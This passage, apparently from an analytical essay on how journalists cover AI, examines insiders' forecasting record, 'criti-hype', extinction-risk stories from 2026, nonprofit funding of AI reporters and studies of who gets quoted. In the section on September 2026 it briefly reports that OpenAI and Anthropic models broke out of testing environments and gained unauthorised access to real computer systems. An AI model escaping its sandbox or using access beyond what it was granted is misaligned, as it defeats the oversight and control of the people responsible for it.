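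The two defences are hard to combine. If insiders were right about how fast AI would advance, the cautious coverage of 2021 and 2022 gave readers a less accurate picture than the companies did, and its caution doesn't count in its favour. If the cautious reporters were right, there was less reason to trust the insiders. A defender can keep both defences by arguing that reporters should be sceptical about safety or fairness but trust insiders on technical progress. But this gives up the simple claim that negative coverage is evidence of good coverage.

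### What insiders know

One argument for quoting insiders is that they have access outsiders lack. A company's researchers use a new model before anybody outside can. They see unpublished test results and know which methods failed and how much computing power the next version will get. A professor without that access has to infer most of this from published papers and products already on sale. If a newspaper refused to quote anyone with a financial stake, it would lose the people best placed to say what is coming. The same would be true in reporting on a new drug, because its developers know the most about it.

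In a Fortune (2025) report on the gap between academics and company leaders, Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested a more innocent explanation for insiders' optimism than the usual charge that they exaggerate. He said that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies investing in them. If he is right, executives may believe everything they say, and an interviewer who looks for dishonesty will find none. Their views are still unrepresentative, because a reporter who talks only to company staff is sampling from a group that selected itself for optimism.

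Events of the last two years have mostly supported the optimists. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The least accurate forecasts came from the general public and from superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. Both groups expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks only slightly. A reader who took "six months" from an executive to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

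| What people were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
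| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving an open mathematics problem of the highest rank | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Solution announced in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two rows were higher than most people's. The last row is the most striking because the respondents were specialists who had published at leading conferences, and they answered as recently as December 2024. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who saw this coming. When he predicted it in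 July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". A newspaper that had left out Schmidt as an interested party and quoted Marcus as an independent voice would have given readers only the view that turned out to be wrong.

The superforecasters matter most for the dispute about sources. They are close to ideal by the standards of conflict-of-interest rules, since few of them sell AI and their reputations rest on accuracy. Their forecasts were still less accurate than those of people with a stake in AI, so impartiality does not make up for knowing less about the subject.

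### How much the forecast record proves

Todd was assessing his own work as well as other people's. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of accepting executives' hype uncritically, so he had a reputation to defend. His earlier predictions were also partly informal, which left him some freedom in how he scored them. He is open about his misses, however, such as giving AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

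The same difficulty affects the comparison between groups. Members of a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025 answered fixed questions with numbers and dates, whereas an executive who tells an interviewer that something will happen "soon" has made a much looser prediction. "Slightly too optimistic" is also a rather generous description, since 18 months is three times as long as six. The delay may be trivial for a reader who wants to know where AI is heading, but it could be expensive for a hospital that has laid off its radiologists because of the announced date.

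The 18 months were also unusual, and favoured people who habitually expect rapid progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and the faster trend continued. Todd says his own forecasts were low partly because he was unsure in early 2025 whether it would. People who habitually expect rapid progress would have forecast badly if AI had stalled. Some of the executives' accuracy may also come from their control over the work rather than from foresight. A chief executive who expects better results in mathematics can assign researchers and computers to that goal, which a superforecaster cannot do.

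However, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, follows twelve well-known predictions and had settled five by August 2026, only one of which had come true. The misses included predictions by the heads of three vendors: Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

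Five predictions are far too few to estimate anybody's accuracy, especially since the site picks the loudest. The result also conflicts less with Todd's than it seems to, because the two treat late events differently. If an event happens six months after the predicted deadline, the Ledger counts the prediction as a miss, whereas Todd would call it a little optimistic. The two records suggest that executives have been better at predicting what AI will be able to do than when it will do it.

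They also show that people outside the companies can be well informed. The Ledger's single success is a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the most accurate forecasts that Todd discusses is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by forecasters who were not working for a vendor. By his account, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described. Access to unreleased models evidently helps, but outsiders can learn a lot by following published results closely. A newspaper that wants an informed view of the next two years can therefore consult people other than executives and sceptical professors.

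### Right about capability, interested in the rest

If company leaders had predicted every benchmark result perfectly, reporters would have good reason to ask them what AI will soon be able to do. But reporters also ask them whether their products are safe, how many jobs will disappear and what the law should require, and accurate benchmark predictions are very little evidence that they are reliable on these subjects.

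Geoffrey Hinton's best-known prediction shows that expertise in an AI technique is different from expertise in the work it might replace. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years. Few people were better qualified to judge where the technique was going. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country was short of them. The Ledger marks the prediction wrong because employment grew, although Hinton's words were about how well the software would perform. Even if he had been right about performance, his advice would have been bad. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what else radiologists do and who is liable for a mistake, and a hospital manager would have known more than Hinton about all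 of these.

Todd's record has a similar gap. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated the technology, for example on mathematics tests, but correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. When an article moves from an executive's account of a new model to the same executive's estimate of how many office jobs it will replace, readers get no warning that insiders have done well on the first subject but have no special record on the second.

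Expertise and interest are harder to separate in stories about regulation. Reporters should ask a vendor's staff what a proposed test would cost and whether it would detect the danger that concerns legislators. But whether the test is worth the cost depends on how much risk the public should bear for faster progress, and an engineer's opinion on that counts for no more than a nurse's. The company also gains or loses money depending on the answer. On safety, it may hold the only copy of the relevant test results, so reporters need its staff as sources but should not rely on them to judge the results.

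A source with a known bias can be useful if readers are able to correct for it. Todd's rule does this for executives' dates by stretching six months to as many as 18. That rule was possible because people could check the forecasts once the dates arrived. A claim that a law would drive AI research abroad is seldom tested, because legislators who believe it will not pass the law. Without a track record to correct by, readers can only consider what the speaker stands to gain, which the article has to tell them.

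## The case that warnings about AI also serve interests

People who warn about AI can also have something to gain. Some press critics think vendors profit from stories about catastrophe because they make AI sound powerful. The industry's allies complain instead that foundations worried about AI pay for some of the reporting on it, and that this hurts vendors.

### How "criti-hype" changed its meaning

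The word "criti-hype" comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021), he welcomed most of the growing literature on technology's problems, but objected to critics who accept a seller's account of what a technology can do and only change the verdict from wonderful to terrible. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Mark Zuckerberg, who tells investors that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds supports that claim.

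Vinsel was criticising other critics, and he did so again in 2024 when, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who deplore the harms of technology tend to study newly hyped inventions that hardly anybody uses yet. Other writers applied the term "criti-hype" to companies. Vice gave a podcast about Vinsel's essay a title saying that Big Tech wants people to think AI will kill us all. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

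Vinsel's accusation requires showing only that a critic believed a vendor's claim without checking it. Jones's accusation also requires evidence that the people raising the alarm benefit from it.

### The extinction stories of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the risk at more than 10 per cent over the next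 decade.

Journalists had good reason to take notice. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

The Associated Press story, which ran as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), quoted Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. The agency tried to reach Coxon and both companies. It also mentioned unnamed sceptics who see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), quoted Coxon, Hubinger and OpenAI's chief scientist. Neither agency quoted an AI researcher from outside the two companies, and AFP did not explain how Hubinger had arrived at his number. More usefully,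 it reported his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for making sure that an AI more capable than people would obey them.

Some news coverage repeated the number without all of its qualifications. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omitted the ten-year period and Hubinger's view of current models from its headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline, but told readers of the local news site SFist that the current risk was low and that the estimate applied to a future without proper safeguards. AFP gave the figure without the condition about safeguards. That condition matters because a 10 per cent chance of disaster if nobody adds safeguards is a much milder claim than a 10 per cent chance after allowing for whatever safeguards people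 will add.

Press critics soon objected to the coverage. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought it left readers of the debate without enough answers. Bode (2026) was much harsher in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writing that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had offered no evidence, yet *The New York Times* had treated him as a brave rebel. In his view, the panic helped companies exaggerate what their software could do, made it easier to pass laws that protect them, and distracted the public from other harms. Psychologists can test the claim about distraction by experiment. Jones complained in October that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked what the numbers were based on.

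The critics are right about the round numbers. Insiders have forecast technical progress well, but nobody has a track record of estimating the odds of extinction. A reporter could at least have asked Hubinger what would make him raise or lower the figure.

But the critics were careless too. Bode described Coxon as believing that software had become sentient and was considering killing everyone, but the posts AP quoted were about what systems "will soon be" able to do. Jones listed loss of control among the fears that had not come to pass, although two companies had lost control of models during tests a few months earlier. Those incidents are very far from extinction, but they are evidence for that fear. Jones also conceded that an AI that built bioweapons or attacked critical infrastructure would be a serious risk. Jones's essay first appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a campaign against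 AI's harms, so it also came from an interested source.

### Does alarm sell AI?

A warning can be both self-serving and true. A roofer who says the roof will leak wants the job, but the homeowner still has to check the roof. The theory that AI warnings are marketing concerns only why people give them, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Staff who resign do not fit easily with the claim that warnings about AI are marketing. A company using alarm to sell its products would want it to come from executives who also explain why customers can trust the company. Anthropic sells itself as more responsible than its rivals, and Coxon announced just before its share sale that it was not acting responsibly. The next day Sanders cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" and promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and AP noted that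 both companies had seen earlier high-profile resignations over safety. None of this rules out a financial interest. Bode says that Coxon had already made a small fortune, and a former employee who kept shares would still gain from a successful flotation. Neither agency told readers whether Coxon had kept any shares, although readers would expect to be told this about someone praising the company.

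People with nothing to sell have also raised the alarm. Türk doesn't work for an AI company, and university scientists signed the 2023 declaration that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Jones's version of criti-hype can't explain their warnings. Vinsel's version might, because an academic can be misled by a vendor's claims without earning anything from them. But Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of advanced AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he can't have got the idea from their publicity.

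Companies' behaviour towards regulation fits the theory only in part. Jones suspects that vendors that ask for regulation want rules that would burden their rivals. Anthropic's record can be read that way. In February 2026 it removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined more than 1,000 technology workers in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. The pledge had restrained only Anthropic, whereas a coordinated slowdown would restrain everyone and might keep today's leaders ahead. Anthropic's explanation was that less cautious companies would dominate the industry if it paused alone. That argument is also reasonable, and either motive would lead to the same conduct.

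OpenAI's record is much harder to explain as marketing. During the dispute over SB 53, a California bill on advanced AI, it subpoenaed some of its critics. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* attributed this to a suspicion that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were behind the critics. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces an account from the nonprofit Encode accusing the company of trying to intimidate critics into silence. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said it had "worked to improve the bill". If frightening stories sold its products, the company would have little reason to go after people who help spread them. The Nation (2026) thought OpenAI was unhappy with how the press had recently covered it, and connected this with its purchase of the technology show TBPN.

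Some defenders of the marketing theory would count a company's support for regulation as an attempt to hold back rivals, and its opposition as ordinary self-interest. The theory then fits whatever a company does, so it predicts nothing. It is more useful as a question about a particular statement, such as whether the proposed remedy would also hurt the speaker. Amodei's coordinated slowdown would hurt Anthropic, though less than a pause by Anthropic alone.

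### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI was frustrated by the story's funding rather than its reporting, and complained privately to NBC that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the author. Tarbell is a nonprofit that runs a one-year fellowship, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom (Tarbell Center, *Fellowship*). OpenAI's representatives pointed out that Tarbell got some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risk and was mentioned in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection.

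OpenAI declined to comment on the complaint to Semafor, the news site that published Tani's account, and nobody at NBC replied on the record. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said there was "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output". He said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. A spokeswoman for Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest funder, said the organization was not involved in coverage decisions.

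Tani thought editors should hesitate before taking on journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view, though he credited the fellows with real scoops. He disclosed that Semafor had briefly had a Tarbell fellow and had ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

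Other outlets also reported the subpoenas, so the facts of NBC's story did not depend on who paid for it. But the reporter had a conflict of interest by the standard definition, because a group in the story helped fund the reporter's fellowship. OpenAI's complaint was self-serving but correct, and NBC should have told readers about the conflict on the day of publication.

### Who pays for Tarbell

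Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute | $2.1 million | 8% |
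| EA Infrastructure Fund | Fund linked to effective altruism | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | Group named in NBC's story | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | Mostly individuals | $39,000 | 0.2% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI could destroy humanity. The total includes money from 2026, so the institute's share was larger when NBC published, but it was still a minor funder. NBC disclosed the institute's funding because the institute appeared in the story. Readers of an article critical of OpenAI might have been more interested to know that Tarbell's main funder has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. This weakens the division between vendors and their critics, because some of the people funding the warnings also invested in a vendor.

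The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It didn't compare the fellows with AI reporters who have no outside funding, so the finding means little, since regulation is a common subject for anyone who covers AI. The other topics it listed included eating disorders, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Bode and Jones accuse the press of neglecting several of these present harms. The fellows' topics therefore fit a general interest in AI's harms better than a campaign about extinction.

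Outside money can still influence coverage before anyone writes an article. Downes, a commentator on education and technology, points out that the Tarbell Center has already exercised its influence by choosing the fellows, whatever firewall comes afterwards. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But in an appeal to donors, it listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale AI risk among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, and blamed that scepticism on a lack of engagement with the evidence. A funder that believes this could choose fellows on merit and still prefer applicants who share its view, because it would see their agreement as a sign that they understand the subject.

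The money also affects which subjects reporters can afford to cover. A Tarbell Center fundraising page describes grants of up to $15,000 for reporting on harms from advanced models, the workings of leading AI companies, and lobbying. These are good subjects, and newsrooms neglect the expensive ones. A reporter who wanted two months to find out whether an AI tutor helps poor children would have to find funding elsewhere. The same page estimates that there are only a few dozen full-time AI reporters, so 16 fellows in 2025 were a large addition.

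Some testimony suggests that the fellows do careful work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after dealing with several fellows as a source. He said they had read his papers, made fewer factual errors than the average journalist and often asked critical questions. He shares many of the concerns of Tarbell's funders, so he may not be the best judge of whether the fellows' reporting is balanced, but he was well placed to notice mistakes about his own research.

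Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot programme of grants to newsrooms for 2026, but in October 2026 it announced that it would distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The money can go to newsrooms, media ventures and series, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the donor as close to the AI safety movement. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Vendors also pay for journalism, and a week earlier OpenAI had added $10 million in cash and product credits to a fellowship programme for local news.

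Funders with other views of AI also support reporters. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses the industry of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and offers nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's current effects. A rule that disqualified funders for having opinions about AI would exclude this programme as well as Tarbell's.

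### Grants, salaries and shares

A reporter's grant creates a different incentive from a source's shares. A source who owns shares in a vendor can profit from a single favourable article, because the shares rise when investors think well of the company. A Tarbell fellow gets the same stipend, up to $70,000 under the 2025 terms, whether the article praises OpenAI or attacks it. The newsroom's editors can reject the article, and Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles.

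The stipend is closer to a salary, since the fellow lives on it for a year. But an executive's employer usually has a direct interest in what the article says about its products, whereas Tarbell's funders have no direct interest in most AI stories. The firewall also has a limit, because Tarbell has paid for some fellows to stay at their newsrooms for another 12 months. A fellow who hopes for an extension might avoid annoying the people who grant it, even if nobody asks them to. Tani observed that fellows have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which is some evidence against this, given who the main funders are.

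A promise of editorial independence means less when an outlet covers its funder. OpenAI has promised to respect TBPN's independence, but the show covers the industry its owner competes in. Tarbell's in-house publication, *Transformer*, has fewer stories with this conflict. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* openly states its view that there is a real chance of radically powerful AI and of large risks from it. *Transformer* discloses its relationship with funders when it reports on them or interviews their staff, and forbids its own staff to own shares in individual companies it covers. Under that disclosure rule, NBC's first version would have included the note about the Future of Life Institute, which NBC added after OpenAI complained.

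## Who is quoted, and whether it changes the story

Conflicts of interest among sources in AI news matter more if such sources are common and if articles would read differently without them. Researchers have counted the people in AI news several times since 2018. Their figures for industry's share range from 13 to 80 per cent, largely because they counted different things.

### Five counts

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles had an industry news peg, a figure Nielsen later cited in his article on AI hype. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* reports that the analysis covered 760 articles and that 33 per cent of the unique sources in them came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and six times the share from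 government.

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the press release for the factsheet, gave the figure as a third of articles rather than a third of unique sources. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12 per cent of the articles, or about 90, but counts as only one unique source. Two-thirds of the people cited did not come from industry, so "dominated" describes what prompted the stories better than it describes their sources. Outsiders quoted in a story about a running shoe with AI in it are still discussing the industry's product.

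Many academics also work for companies. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Reuters Institute, 2019), by the same three researchers and Anne Schulz, identified the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and searched for their names in 34 British and 80 American outlets, going back to 1980. All 300 had a university email address, but 49 also had an industry affiliation. Those 49, 16 per cent of the list, received 64.8 per cent of the news mentions and 18.3 per cent of the academic citations.

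After adjusting for citations, field, gender and career length, the researchers estimated that scholars with industry ties received 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, but they warned that these estimates were very uncertain. Simple averages from their published shares give ratios of about 8 and 11. A few famous people account for most of the difference. Twelve scholars received 64.1 per cent of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties, while more than half of the scholars in each country received none. Women made up 6 per cent of the list and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions.

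Companies recruit prominent researchers, so a professor with a job at Google may have been famous before taking it, as the Reuters Institute acknowledged. The list also left out less cited academics and anyone who worked only for a company, so it shows which highly cited computer scientists got into the news, but not what share of all sources they made up.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports a count of people quoted or mentioned in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. The commercial technology industry accounted for 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned, while 3.5 per cent of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. The difference suggests that people from the industry were more likely than others to be quoted when they were mentioned, by about 30 per cent if everyone quoted was also counted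 as mentioned.

Barakat's article doesn't give the number of news stories in the sample, so readers can't tell how much chance may have affected these percentages. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, and the article invites readers to get in touch about diversifying the sources that the media cite. The firm therefore has some interest in finding a lack of diversity.

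The most detailed count comes from Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025). They collected articles from one quality paper and one tabloid each in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, published from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before ChatGPT launched. Eleven coders identified every passage that interpreted AI in some way and recorded who was speaking. A passage might, for example, present AI as a helper with daily tasks or a threat to jobs. The coders found 6,841 such interpretations in 1,588 articles.

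Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, business speakers 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent. Industry's share looks small because this count includes journalists, whom most other researchers don't count as sources. Without them, business speakers supplied 916 of the remaining 2,561 interpretations, or 36 per cent, and scientists 31 per cent.

Zai and colleagues also used software to identify the people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences. Politicians had the largest share, at 32.8 per cent, ten times the share the human coders had found. Journalists' share fell to 14.6 per cent. The software would count a president who opens a chip factory even if the article didn't quote him, and it would miss a reporter who calls the factory a turning point. The Canadian name counts have the same limitation.

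Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles from three American newspapers. Of these, 155 cited someone working for a company, 35 cited a politician or official, and 8 cited an activist. Altogether, 167 articles, or 80 per cent, cited at least one invested source, meaning someone with a stake in the AI product under discussion.

| Who counted | Coverage | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, with Howard | 760 articles, six UK outlets, eight months, published in 2018 | Unique sources | 33% from industry, about 17% from universities |
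| Reuters Institute | 300 highly cited AI academics in 114 UK and US outlets, 1980 to September 2019 | Mentions by name | 65% went to the 16% with industry ties |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, eight outlets in four countries, November 2020 to November 2022 | Interpretations of AI | 13% from business, or 36% without journalists |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles | 80% cited an invested source |
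| Barakat | *The New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% from commercial technology |

### Why 33 and 67 per cent are not a trend

The same coverage could produce the numbers in both the first and last rows of the table, so they do not show that industry's share of sources doubled in six years. Suppose a newspaper quotes 30 people about AI. Ten come from industry, and the paper quotes each of them in four articles. The other twenty are outsiders who appear once each. Industry then supplies 10 of the 30 different people, which is 33 per cent, and 40 of the 60 appearances, which is 67 per cent.

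Barakat doesn't say in her article whether she counted each person only once. If she did, this explanation fails, but other differences remain. The British figure covers six outlets with different politics, while the American one covers a single newspaper. "Industry" can include a shoe manufacturer that advertises an AI feature, while "commercial technology" sounds narrower. The choice of articles also matters, because a sample with many stories about technology companies' business will include many people from those companies. One story in Barakat's sample was about a lawsuit that X, formerly Twitter, had brought against a group studying antisemitic posts.

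Industry's share may really have grown. After ChatGPT, a few firms had the most advanced systems, so reporters had more reason to call them. Testing this would require applying the same codebook to the same newspapers in both periods. It would also require counting people and appearances separately, because a rise in appearances alone could mean that reporters had come to rely more on a few executives.

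The latest of these counts ends in March 2024, so none of them covers who is quoted now. Critics still complain about missing voices. Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, objected that reporting on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI presented the case as one that would shape the future but never covered whose futures were at stake. Counting the sources in the trial coverage could test the part of this complaint about who got to speak. The two wire stories about Jacob Coxon's resignation also fit the complaint, since they quoted no outside AI researchers, but two controversial stories are weak evidence about a year of news.

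A new count would also have to account for copied quotes. One British tabloid reporter told the Reuters Institute's researchers about rewriting material that someone else had gathered, which the reporter described as close to stealing. One interview with a chief executive can therefore appear in a dozen outlets, and a count of appearances would record twelve decisions to quote the executive even though only one journalist did the interview.

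### Articles that cite only the makers

Vicsek and colleagues also compared the tone of articles with different sources. Their coders judged whether benefits or costs were more prominent in each article. The article counts below correspond to the study's published percentages. As before, the invested sources include university researchers who were building the product.

| Sources cited | Articles | Benefit frame dominant | Neither dominant | Cost frame dominant |
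|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 37 (71%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (21%) |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 53 (46%) | 25 (22%) | 37 (32%) |
| No invested source | 41 | 5 (12%) | 7 (17%) | 29 (71%) |

The top and bottom rows are almost mirror images. Researchers often summarise a difference like this with an odds ratio. The odds of a benefit frame are the number of articles with that frame divided by the number with a cost frame, leaving out articles in which neither was dominant. When only makers spoke, the odds were 37 to 11, or about 3.4. When no invested source spoke, they were 5 to 29, or about 0.17. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

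(37 ÷ 11) ÷ (5 ÷ 29) ≈ 19.5

A benefit frame was dominant in 71 per cent of maker-only articles and 12 per cent of articles in the other group. Maker-only articles were therefore about six times as likely to be favourable, not twenty times as the odds ratio might suggest. Odds ratios exaggerate such comparisons when the outcome is common.

The estimate also depends on very few articles. If the 208 articles were a random sample of similar coverage, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 6 to 62. If the coders had classified three of the 29 cost-framed articles in the bottom row as benefit-framed, the ratio would have fallen from 19.5 to 11. The association would still be strong, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

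The middle row is more useful to an editor. Reporters are usually advised to keep the company's comments and add an outsider, and the closest comparison is between the first two rows. The odds of a benefit frame were 3.4 in maker-only articles and 1.4 in mixed ones, an odds ratio of about 2.3. The confidence interval runs from just above 1 to about 5, so the data are compatible with almost no difference. The odds ratio between mixed articles and those with no invested source is much larger, at about 8. Most of the twentyfold difference in odds therefore comes from comparing articles that include a maker with articles that don't, and these are probably about different subjects.

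### Why the gap is not the effect of the sources

A story about the launch of the company's program for reading chest X-rays will cite the company because it is launching the product. A story two years later about patients whose tumours the program missed will cite patients, their lawyers and perhaps a regulator. The launch story will probably be more favourable, even if its reporter is just as sceptical, because the subject determines both the tone and the sources. Interviewing the company's head of research for the second story wouldn't make it favourable.

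A story's tone can also affect who is quoted. A reporter who has already decided that a product doesn't work will look for people who can explain why. A company's press office may offer interviews for a launch but refuse to comment on the missed tumours, so the critical story has no invested source. These choices would produce a large odds ratio even if quotes had no influence on tone.

The comparison is also uneven because the 41 articles in the last group include some that cite no source. An opinion column may argue fiercely without quoting anyone. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google, wrote a critical piece in *The Washington Post* in June 2022 that Vicsek and colleagues quote from. In an article like that, the critics are the authors rather than the sources. Grouping such columns with news reports makes it impossible to tell how much of the negative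 tone came from independent sources and how much from columnists.

Differences between the newspapers are another possible explanation. *The Wall Street Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was the most favourable of the three papers. Benefits were the dominant frame in 58 per cent of its articles, compared with 38 per cent at *The New York Times* and 29 per cent at *The Washington Post*. If the *Journal* also relied more on makers, part of the apparent effect of sources would be due to the newspaper.

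The published figures are enough to show that this can't be the main explanation. The *Journal* had 58 articles with a dominant benefit frame and 27 with a dominant cost frame, and the *Post* had 14 and 24. Take the most extreme case, in which the newspaper alone determined the tone, all the maker-only articles came from the *Journal* and all those without an invested source came from the *Post*. The odds ratio would then be:

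(58 ÷ 27) ÷ (14 ÷ 24) ≈ 3.7

That is far short of 19.5. The choice of newspaper can explain some of the gap, but most of it must come from the sources themselves, the subjects or the reporters' prior opinions. The subject seems the most likely of these to matter a great deal, but the published table doesn't include it.

The tone of an article can be a misleading guide to the attitudes of the people it cites. Zai and colleagues coded what each speaker said and found that, when politicians took a side, 114 of their 151 statements were favourable, about the same proportion as among scientists. Yet in Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 63 per cent of the 35 articles citing politicians or officials had a dominant cost frame, and only 14 per cent had a dominant benefit frame.

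The two teams studied different newspapers and countries, which may explain some of the difference. But the findings are also compatible. A negative article about a surveillance scandal may include a minister's promise that AI will create jobs, because the scandal led the reporter to call the minister. The events covered, rather than the sources, could also explain why 56 per cent of articles that cite former employees of technology companies had a dominant cost frame. Some of these articles covered Google's dismissal of Gebru, which would have been bad news for the company whoever the reporter quoted.

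### What reporters add

The 11 maker-only articles in which costs were more prominent are evidence that reporters don't have to adopt their sources' view. Vicsek and colleagues read these articles closely and found that the journalists had voiced their own negative opinions. A reporter can quote a founder's account of a product and then explain what the product can't do.

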